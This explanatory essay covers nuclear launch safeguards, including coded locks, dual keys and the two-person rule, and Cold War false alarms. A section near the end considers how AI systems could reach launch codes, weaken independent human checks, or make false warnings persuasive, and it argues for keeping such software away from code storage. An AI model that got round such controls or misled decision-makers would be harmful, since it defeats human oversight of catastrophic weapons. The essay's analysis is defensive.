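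AI could also weaken the case for relying on submarines. Kimball warns that using AI to track nuclear forces at sea and on land could make states less confident that they could retaliate. If submarines became easy to find, more governments might be tempted by automatic launch, although an automatic system could still fire only the weapons that had survived the attack.

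## What coded locks, dual keys and two-person rules guarantee

Governments worried that the wrong person might launch a nuclear weapon long before anyone proposed letting a machine do it. An officer might fire without orders, or an ally might seize the American weapons on its soil. Since 1945 the United States has guarded against such cases with custodians, keys, coded locks and rules about who may be alone with a weapon. These measures have a longer record than any other form of human control over nuclear launch.

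*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) starts from the problem of ensuring that the weapons go off only when "directed and authorized". It considers the dangers posed by accidents, terrorists, allies, and battlefield commanders acting on their own, but not the danger of a president ordering a launch because of a false warning.

### Civilian custody

At first, controlling the bomb meant physically holding it. In July 1945 an army general signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test device. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) treats this as the first transfer of an atomic weapon's nuclear parts. A year later Congress gave the bombs to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which had to hand them over only on the president's order. According to the Federation of American Scientists, early bombs had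 no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. In July 1948 Harry Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

The armed services wanted to hold the bombs themselves. Their officers argued that they would need them at once in an emergency, and that the men who would use a bomb in battle needed to have handled and repaired it first. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons needed constant expert inspection, which he thought soldiers could not provide. By April 1948, the two sides had nonetheless agreed on procedures for an emergency handover.

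This arrangement suited a small, slow nuclear force. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947, and its bomber command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 the command had cut that to two hours, and it could no longer wait for civilians to deliver the bombs. The Pentagon won full custody of the weapons at its own storage sites in 1959.

Civilian custody kept the military from using a bomb without the president's approval. As a side effect, it caused a delay that later devices mostly did not. Moving a bomb from a civilian store to an aircraft took time, during which somebody could discover that the reason for moving it was false.

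### American warheads on allied missiles

In December 1957 NATO's leaders agreed to stockpile American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. Because American law did not let other countries possess the warheads, small American detachments kept them while the allies ran the aircraft and missiles. The rule was that getting a warhead without authorization should take "an act of force".

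For slower weapons, such as the Honest John rocket, the American custodian withheld a part that the warhead needed to detonate. The Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey had to be ready sooner, and the Pentagon thought that removing a part would delay them too much. It instead used a dual-key system, in which an American officer and a host-country officer each had to turn a key before the weapon would work.

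Officials in Washington disagreed about what the second key secured. The Pentagon accepted that the two keys put the missile under joint control, but maintained that the United States still had full possession of the warhead because an American officer could stop the launch. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought that if both countries had to act to launch the missile, they possessed the weapon jointly, which the law did not allow. Representative Chet Holifield, his colleague on the committee, was more worried about aircraft. He thought an American bomb on a parked allied plane was nearly as secure as one in a guarded bunker, but that the United States lost possession of it when the plane took off.

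Anderson had the stronger argument about the keys. A veto is valuable, but it gives less control than possession, and the Pentagon itself said that its custody of these missiles rested partly on an agreement with the host government. If that government had broken the agreement, a small group of Americans on a foreign base would have had to enforce the veto.

Unlike coded locks, the dual key could bring in a second government's judgment on whether to launch. A British prime minister who doubted the American warning could have withheld the British key. It is unclear how much this mattered in practice. According to the Federation of American Scientists, under a 1958 agreement the two governments would decide jointly on using the weapons, but only as far as the "circumstances at the time" allowed. The two officers at the controls would have been following orders from their own governments and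 had no duty to assess the warning themselves.

### What the congressional visitors found in 1960

In November and December 1960 Holifield led a subcommittee to 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. At some bases, allied planes stood on alert with complete American bombs attached, about fifteen minutes from takeoff. NATO's supreme commander had approved the practice in January without telling the Joint Committee, and his order had taken effect in July.

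The subcommittee's report, which the US Department of Defense reprints at length, accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. In a closed hearing two years later, Holifield told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the United States had "just a token custody". He feared sabotage, spying and "a Colonel's Revolt" in countries with unstable governments.

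The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014) describes an episode from the same months. A senior member of the Los Alamos staff met an American soldier guarding nuclear bombs on West German fighter-bombers and advised him to shoot at the bombs if he ever became worried that someone would misuse them. This advice was not in any written procedure. The visitor had to improvise because American control of the bombs depended on one armed soldier.

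The subcommittee recommended fitting a coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), to every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. Security would then depend less on the guard, because anyone who took a weapon would still need its code to make it work.

### Kennedy's memorandum

Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, a consultant to the committee, had suggested an electronic device whose master control would stay in American hands. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico began a crash program to develop coded electromechanical locks. They first called the device a "prescribed action link" and later changed "prescribed" to "permissive", which sounded less like a restriction to officers who disliked the idea.

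John F. Kennedy took up the problem soon after he became president. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes an April 1961 directive on securing the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. In May he stopped shipping additional weapons for allied forces and did not resume until a year later.

Before he decided on the locks, he asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what they could achieve. Wiesner's reply is attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), the memorandum known as NSAM 160. He separated four possible aims, each harder to meet than the one before:

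1. to stop a single psychotic person from setting off a weapon;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make sure that a weapon would not work for a group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

All four aims concern people who have no right to use the weapon. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly met the first, and that the new locks would probably meet it fully. He thought the locks would also "certainly deter" unauthorized use by troops under pressure. He left the legal question to others and said nobody could fully achieve the fourth aim without more research.

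He also priced five programs. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter warheads and the bombs for allied planes on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every weapon assigned to NATO for allied or American forces, including those based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected it to cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the program ahead of almost everything else the government was building.

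Kennedy included American forces, which made the lock a means of controlling his own commanders as well as his allies. But NSAM 160 did not settle who would hold the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, even the custodial officer standing next to the weapon, which would leave the weapon as ready to fire as before. A PAL therefore gives control to whoever has the code, and it guarantees presidential control only if the president, or somebody close to him, keeps the code until he decides.

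### The objections to the locks

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and incoming NATO commander, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 that the locks were useful in certain areas. He did not want them on weapons that only Americans could reach. He said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American units might be left with weapons that did not work. "We can be disarmed in effect," he warned, by a device that somebody had rushed through.

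This objection was serious because Holifield's group had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. A code sent over a public telephone line may never arrive, in which case the lock fails the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

Wiesner had answered much of this in May. He wrote that the lock was a simple mechanism and that people generally agreed it would not make the weapon itself less reliable. Any president who meant to control nuclear use already needed a way to send a "go" order, and could send the number with it. If necessary, the president could release the numbers to the units in advance.

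Communications are most likely to fail in a crisis, so that is when a president would be most tempted to release the codes early. After that, the locks would no longer restrain the people holding the weapons. The American system concentrates on preventing unauthorized use before the president gives an order, but an article in War on the Rocks argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

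The Joint Committee had been the first in Congress to champion the locks, but it largely agreed with Lemnitzer about American ships. Holifield said the program had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated", and he saw no need for a device that might delay weapons that were completely in American hands. He had wanted the locks to protect against saboteurs and mutinous colonels in allied countries. Kennedy's advisers also worried about Americans. In January 1961 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war "on his own initiative".

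### Later locks and protection against accidents

Wiesner recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons, so that the option would always exist. Later PALs took this approach. They use longer codes and accept only a limited number of wrong attempts. Some also let the custodians disable a weapon permanently, without a nuclear explosion, if they are about to lose it. With separate codes for separate groups of weapons, a president can release some and leave the rest locked.

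These locks are easy to confuse with devices that guard against accidents. If an aircraft carrying a bomb crashes and burns, a code offers no assurance about what fire or stray electricity will do to the bomb's wiring. Sandia's engineers therefore designed the stronglink, a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators unless it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Sandia Lab News (2013) dates the first stronglinks to the 1960s and describes the aim as making weapons safer without making them less reliable. Other parts are meant to fail early in a fire, so that the weapon is inoperable before the stronglink can fail. Sensors also keep a warhead from arming until they detect the motion of a real flight.

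*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) traces several of the safety features to accidents and most of the control features to political worries. A missile could also malfunction without a crash or an intruder. A 1962 Air Force checklist, quoted by Blair (2015), warned Minuteman crews that one kind of alarm meant about half of the conditions for a launch were already met, and that one more error could start the countdown.

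### Which forces went without

NSAM 160 covered weapons assigned to NATO but did not mention the Minuteman missiles then entering silos in the American West. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding on locks for those missiles.

Missile submarines got coded controls much later. The Federation of American Scientists reports that American crews could technically launch without contact with national leaders until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing a coded control device for all submarine missiles, 35 years after Kennedy's memorandum. Until then, protection against an unauthorized launch of the country's most survivable weapons depended on the crews' discipline and on the number of people who had to cooperate on board.

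Britain has relied on its officers even more. In 1966 the government's scientific adviser on defense, Solly Zuckerman, recommended PALs for British weapons. The Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders, according to archive papers that the BBC reported in 2007. The air force's bombs had mechanical keys but no coded lock when Britain retired the last of them in 1998, and the crews of British missile submarines do not need a code from London to launch. The reason is partly professional pride and partly practical, since the prime minister's letter of last resort would be useless if the crew needed a code from a government that no longer existed.

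No British or American submarine crew is known to have tried to launch without authority. This is some evidence that discipline works, but a record of a few dozen boats over six decades is too small to establish that the risk is negligible.

### The eight zeros

The best-known dispute about nuclear codes is over how much protection the Minuteman locks provided. Bruce Blair, who served in a Minuteman launch center in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the code for unlocking the missiles to eight zeros and told its crews the code. By his account, it kept that code until 1977 because it feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorized one.

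The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply: "A code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force added that a launch takes two separate processes. Somebody must first unlock the missile, and two launch control centers must then command it to fire, using codes they do not store.

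Blair answered in March 2015 by citing the Air Force's manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches were set to eight zeros "under normal conditions." Given that phrase, the Air Force could still be right, since crews might have received a different number with a launch order in wartime. But Blair notes that the launch checklist had no step for entering one. That step first appears in the March 1978 edition.

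He also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a program called Rivet Save. The command needed to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from it. The crew would then receive the code in the launch order.

Blair campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons and had an interest in making the Air Force look careless, but his documents are still the better evidence. The Air Force's description fits the system after 1977, and its denial may rest on treating the eight zeros as a blank setting rather than a code. If the history is right, the crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles in the room with them until 1977, and any other code they knew would have protected the missiles just as little.

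Blair's charge that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order is weaker, since that order concerned NATO weapons. Even before 1977, one officer could not have launched a missile alone. But the country lacked a technical barrier that only the president's order could remove, although an outsider might have assumed that the lock already in place was one.

Airmen today have to visit the missile sites regularly to change the codes, and a single site can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

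### Ukraine and the missiles it could not fire

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and 176 intercontinental missiles were on Ukrainian territory, nominally the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Ukraine had the silos, the bases and many of the officers, but Moscow still controlled the launch codes and the network that carried them.

The former Soviet republics agreed that the Russian president would decide on nuclear use with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine's leaders therefore had a veto, but unlike the holder of one key in a dual-key system, they had no physical means of enforcing it. Ukraine could neither launch the missiles on its territory nor be sure of stopping Russia from launching them. It gave them up in exchange for money, fuel for its power stations and the security assurances of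 the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

Truman kept control of the bomb by keeping it out of the military's hands. Half a century later, Russia kept control of weapons in Ukraine because it had the codes. That control might not have lasted, because a lock is less reliable against a state with scientists and years to work than against an officer acting on impulse. Analysts still disagree about whether Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons. In 1962, Wiesner said that the locks of his day could not guarantee the safety of a weapon that a foreign power had seized.

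### Two people and a second launch center

The two-person rule is older and simpler than coded locks. It requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls, and each must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule protects against an individual who is disturbed, disloyal or careless.

Launch procedures also require more than one person to act. On an American missile submarine, a launch reportedly needs the captain and three other officers. Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five launch centers with two officers in each. When an order arrives, each crew checks it and turns its keys together at the set time. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as a vote, and the missiles fire once two of the five centers have voted to launch.

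A launch requires votes from two of the five crews, so one rogue crew cannot start a war. Two votes are also enough, so the launch goes ahead even if the other three crews refuse or are dead. Six of the ten officers could decide that the order was wrong and still not stop it. The designers chose a number that met both halves of the always/never requirement, and they left very little room for a crew's own judgment.

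Before voting, the crews check the order against their sealed codes, just as the command center first used the president's card to confirm his identity. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months, and after the 1981 attempt on Ronald Reagan's life, the FBI recovered his card from a hospital trash can. Both lapses threatened the president's ability to order a launch more than they raised the risk of an unauthorized one, since the card alone does not give its finder the authority to order a launch.

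Rules that rely on people work only if people follow them. Blair says that Minuteman crews routinely slept on duty in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force tolerated it. The improved Minuteman lock, the strongest technical barrier to an unauthorized Minuteman launch, came from a plan to relax that rule. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, and planned to let one officer nap during a shift. With only one officer awake, it needed a lock that could prevent an unauthorized launch without depending on the second.

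NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* describes a later lapse. In 2014 an Air Force investigation into drug use uncovered cheating in the launch officers' monthly exams, and the Air Force decertified 92 of the officers. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. These ranged from broken equipment to deliberate rule-breaking, so the total gives little indication of how near any of them came to disaster.

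### Unauthorized use and mistaken use

A launch is unauthorized if someone without the right to order it causes it. It is mistaken if the person with that right orders it because of a false belief, such as that enemy missiles are on the way. The devices above all deal with unauthorized or accidental launches. The last column of this table assumes that an American president has ordered a launch because of a false warning.

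| Safeguard | Whom or what it restrains | Effect on the president's mistaken order |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody, 1946 to the 1950s | The armed forces | Delays it while the bombs change hands |
| Dual key | Either of two allies acting alone | The ally can refuse, if it has time to judge for itself |
| Permissive action link | Anyone without the code | None, because the code comes with the order |
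| Authentication | Anyone pretending to be the president or the command center | None, because the order is genuine |
| Two-person rule and second launch center | A single officer or crew | Almost none, because the crews check the order and not the reason for it |
| Stronglinks and similar devices | Fire, impact and electrical faults | None, because the weapon receives the signals its designers intended |

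Of these safeguards, the last four protect American missiles today. An order based on a misread radar screen passes through them just as a sound one does. This isn't a defect in the locks, because crews who could delay a launch until they were satisfied with the evidence would weaken deterrence and make a decision that belongs to an elected president. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the launch system is "not designed to debate the decision".

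A few people inside the system have noticed the gap. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The procedures he was learning could confirm only that the order came from the president, not that the president was sane.

Public descriptions of the safeguards tend to blur the difference between a failure in the weapon system and a mistake by the president. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command says that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". That may be true of the missiles, the codes and the crews, which are what the officer was describing. But because the president has sole authority to order a launch, his belief about what is happening is a single point of failure for the whole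 chain. Sandia National Laboratories similarly includes "human mistake" among the things that must never cause a detonation. Engineers can do a lot to stop a technician's mistake with a cable from causing one, but they can't stop a president from ordering a launch because he misjudged a warning.

A launch can also be "authorized" without a decision by the sitting president. During the Cold War, some commanders had advance permission to retaliate. Until 1968, their standing orders called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had no part in the attack. Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to change the orders, and he did. The last formal permission of this kind seems to have ended only in 1992. A commander following such orders would have met every test of authorization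 that a lock or an authentication code can apply.

Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, wants the modernization of American nuclear command to put more weight on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment" of the weapons, alongside assuring control and avoiding accidents. Avoiding such use is a harder engineering problem than the other two. A coded lock works because designers can represent authority as a number that only the right person has, but they can't create a number that exists only when a warning is true.

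### What AI changes for these safeguards

The old safeguards are strong protection against an AI system launching weapons by itself. A missile that needs a code from outside and keys held by several people will not fire on a program's output alone. This protection is firmer than a declaration that a human will always decide, because it doesn't depend on the program behaving as its developers expected.

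How much protection coded locks give depends on what the software can reach. The message that orders a launch carries the codes that unlock the missiles, and under General Neuman's proposal to let AI choose the route for launch orders, software would handle that message. Routing an encrypted message doesn't require the ability to write one, and a government could keep the two apart by barring any system that recommends or transmits orders from the place where the codes are made and stored. If it let the same software do all of these jobs for speed, the locks would still protect against misuse by people but not by the software.

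Authentication becomes more valuable as AI gets better at imitating voices and faces. A command center that relied on recognizing the president's voice would now be at serious risk of accepting a fake order, but the American procedure has long required a code. The code, though, authenticates only the order. The president hears from many people before he gives it, and he has no similar code for checking whether an intelligence summary is authentic.

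The two-person rule assumes that the second person is an independent check on the first, and AI could undermine that assumption. It will remain true for the physical act of turning a key. Officers who assess a warning are less clearly independent if they all rely on the same model, and adding a third officer would not help unless he had information from another source.

Rivet Save suggests a more mundane risk. Strategic Air Command relaxed a human safeguard to save on staff once it had a technical one to replace it. Software that watches a control room for unusual behavior could usefully supplement two alert officers, but it would also give budget planners an argument for keeping only one. The 1977 exchange was arguably a good one, since the new lock stopped unauthorized launches better than a sleeping officer did. A similar exchange in a warning center would be worse, because the second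 officer there is needed to question the data as well as to watch his colleague.

Stronger codes and extra keys will not reduce the added risk if AI makes a false warning more convincing. A government that cites its locks as evidence that AI cannot cause a nuclear war is right that they stop a program from firing a missile itself, but it has not addressed the possibility that a program's output could persuade a president to fire one.

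## What stopped the false alarms

No false warning of a nuclear attack is publicly known to have led to a launch order. Computers in both superpowers have shown attacks that were not happening, once with 1,400 missiles on the screen, and people had only minutes to work out that the warnings were false. Whatever made people doubt these warnings protected against a launch, because coded locks would not have helped if a president had believed one.

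Officials quickly recognized some alarms as false. On 5 October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, before officials realized that the radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. Four later alarms have become the standard cases: two American ones in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995.

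### How warnings reached American officers

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American system after the 1980 alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes four command posts: NORAD's own in Colorado, Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate in Maryland. Infrared satellites and the radars built to detect submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analyzed everything and sent its results to the other three posts. For a submarine attack, a duty officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two separate calculations, one from the sensors and one from NORAD.

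The scripted conference calls began with a missile display conference, in which duty officers discussed a puzzling signal. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last kind, the missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

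On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the command posts showed a large number of Soviet missiles. Officers called a threat assessment conference, and ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president aboard. According to *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, an account of all four cases by the MIT specialist Forden, launch crews for the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning.

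Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a top-secret memorandum. Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to him (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute because they had direct lines from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. The conference judged the threat spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

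Popular accounts get several points wrong. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bombers and missiles went on "full alert", but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his claim is compatible with Forden's, since launch crews can receive a warning without a formal change of alert.

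The alarm occurred while NORAD was testing a new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. After a four-month inquiry, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

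It is also unclear how quickly NORAD recognized the error. In December 1979 its officers told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. But according to a 2020 release by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified records, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "attack was underway". According to Brown's memorandum, the whole matter was settled before then. The accounts may measure time from different starting points, or NORAD's formal assessment may have lagged behind doubts elsewhere. If the 2020 version is right, the officers nearest to the faulty computer believed the warning longest, and officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon corrected the mistake.

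NORAD had seen the danger of testing on a live system and asked for a separate computer, but the request failed for "lack of funds". After the alarm, the Pentagon banned anyone from connecting a test computer to the main system without warning everybody first. It also paid for a separate test center. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, puts the cost at $16 million.

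### The call to Brzezinski

The most famous story about the November alarm probably describes a different false alarm. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) accepted this account and its date of 9 November 1979.

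The Archive's 2020 release cast doubt on it. Kimball revised his article that March and moved the call to 3 June 1980. The time of day supports him, because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while Forden puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., when the national security adviser was presumably awake. (UPI (2019) places analysts at their monitors at 3 a.m. in November, perhaps because of the Brzezinski story.) The figure of 2,200 missiles also fits June better, when screens showed 200, 220 and 2,020. But Kimball's revised version still blames software that simulated an attack, which caused the November alarm, not the June one.

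People may be remembering several real calls as one. Odom took one at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written that day, reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land off Oregon. The object was actually an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the "four or five minutes" left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

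So a call to Brzezinski in June 1980 is plausible, but the detail that made it famous, that he was one minute from phoning the president, depends on what he told Gates.

### A failing chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980 a circuit in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

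A screen in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. Within two minutes, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles of another type. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing unusual. Its officers could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else. When staff in Nebraska called, the NORAD officers said they had no sign of a launch.

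Within minutes all the command posts decided the data were false. Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: no satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts.

The alert nevertheless took half an hour to wind down. After people had stopped believing it, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the matter by telling everyone there was no threat. But under the standing procedures, such a conference was a signal to prepare for an attack, so Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. Meanwhile, Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles, according to a military talking paper in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*.

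Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. It recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. GAO also lists a threat assessment conference for this day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that afternoon, records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level.

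A similar alarm had lasted six seconds on 28 May. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the three incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He had earlier said the November alarm provided "considerable reassurance".

A failing circuit could imitate an attack only because the test message looked like an attack warning and no program checked it before it went out. GAO blamed insufficient software checks. The press emphasized the circuit's 46-cent price, but the price explains little. NORAD also couldn't get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, as Brown had to tell a surprised Carter.

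Besides fixing the circuit, NORAD changed the test message's format, added error checks, and installed a screen that showed its officers what they were transmitting. Until officials had reviewed the whole system, the command posts kept a secure telephone line open to one another, according to a White House fact sheet, so that people could overrule a false display by voice. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. The Joint Chiefs extended the principle to other forces. According to Pacific Command's official history, commanders were not to raise their readiness on computer-generated threat data until direct sensor data confirmed it.

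False alarms continued after all this, and GAO told Congress in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped".

### Five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported missiles rising from the American plains. The system had been operating for about a year. Its designers had positioned the satellites to view the edge of the Earth at a glancing angle, so that missiles would appear against the blackness of space and clouds would reflect as little sunlight as possible into the sensors. But that night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected unusually strong sunlight into the satellite's sensor.

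Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the control bunker, had been told repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, but the warning system showed five missiles. He later said he refused to pass on the alert because "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

This is the least well documented of the four cases. Forden relies on press interviews with Petrov, and no Soviet record comparable to Brown's memoranda shows how long Petrov took to decide or what his superiors saw and did. His exact role is also uncertain. If the 1983 system automatically sent its alerts up the chain of command, as the designers of Russia's warning system have described, Petrov's contribution was to tell his superiors that the alert was false, and stopping the alarm also depended on their believing him.

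Forden suggests that Soviet commanders may not have wanted to start a war based on data from a new and unusual system. He also thinks the Soviet Union might have fired if the glare had produced hundreds of apparent launches. Petrov's reasoning would have failed in that case, since it depended on the number of apparent launches being small. Afterwards the Soviet Union apparently put more satellites into a different orbit to view the missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one satellite would always be free of glare.

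### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It was the largest research rocket ever launched there and climbed to nearly 930 miles. To Russian radar crews, it looked like a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. Its path resembled the one such a missile would take to explode a warhead high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The scientists' side had given notice of the launch, but this evidently did not prevent the alarm.

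This alarm reached a higher level of command than the others. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

Forden writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least," to launch a full-scale attack, but his own analysis gives reasons to doubt this. In 1995 Russia still had enough satellites to watch the American missile fields around the clock, so Forden reasonably infers that the display in Yeltsin's briefcase "must have shown" that no mass attack was coming. The satellites could not have identified the rocket, because they were watching Montana and the Dakotas, not the Norwegian Sea. But they could show that the large attack it might have been meant to prepare for had not started.

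The United States later proposed a joint center in Moscow where the two countries would share warning data. Forden expected little from the center, because Russians would hardly trust American officers to warn them of an American attack.

### Which safeguards did the work

| | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did other sensors contradict the alarm? | Yes, within a minute | Yes, from the beginning | No | Probably, as to a larger attack |
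| Did the reading look wrong? | Only partly | Yes, badly | Yes, only five missiles | Not clearly |
| Were relations calm? | Fairly | No | No | Yes |
| How long did people take? | Under six minutes, by Brown's account | Minutes, in an alert of about half an hour | Unknown | Unknown |
| Could people reject the warning? | Yes | Yes, after starting the bombers' engines | Yes, by Petrov's account | Yes |

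Independent sensors are the most likely reason the American false alarms were stopped. The simulated attack in November 1979 was designed to be realistic, so officers could not have relied on its looking odd. But they could compare it with working satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. In June 1980, officers could make the same comparison before anyone had time to study the strange numbers.

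In 1983 Petrov could not make such a comparison. Ground radars could not have detected missiles that had just left their silos, because they would still have been far below the horizon. He had to base his decision on one sensor and his own idea of how a war would begin. His idea was sensible, but it wasn't evidence about what was in the sky. An American president who wanted to destroy Moscow's command bunkers first might have begun with a few missiles.

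Implausible readings are therefore a less dependable safeguard. They helped greatly in June 1980, when the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missile impacts but nobody there had felt any. But in 1995 the Norwegian rocket resembled the sort of single missile that Russian officers had prepared for. Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite danger, asking whether crews searching for the source of stray data would recognize a real attack that came just afterward. Brown had the same fear, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms would not cause a real one to be ignored. An officer who learns to dismiss anything that looks strange protects the "never" half of the always/never requirement but weakens the "always" half.

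Low political tension may make a false alarm more likely to end well, because an officer then needs less evidence to conclude that a machine is broken, but alarms have also ended well in tense years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that low tension in 1979 made officers skeptical from the start, which may well be true. However, the June 1980 alarms came months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and 1983 was one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Petrov's alarm that year came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the KGB's main objective since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Yuri Andropov, who set that objective, was the Soviet leader by the time of Petrov's alarm.

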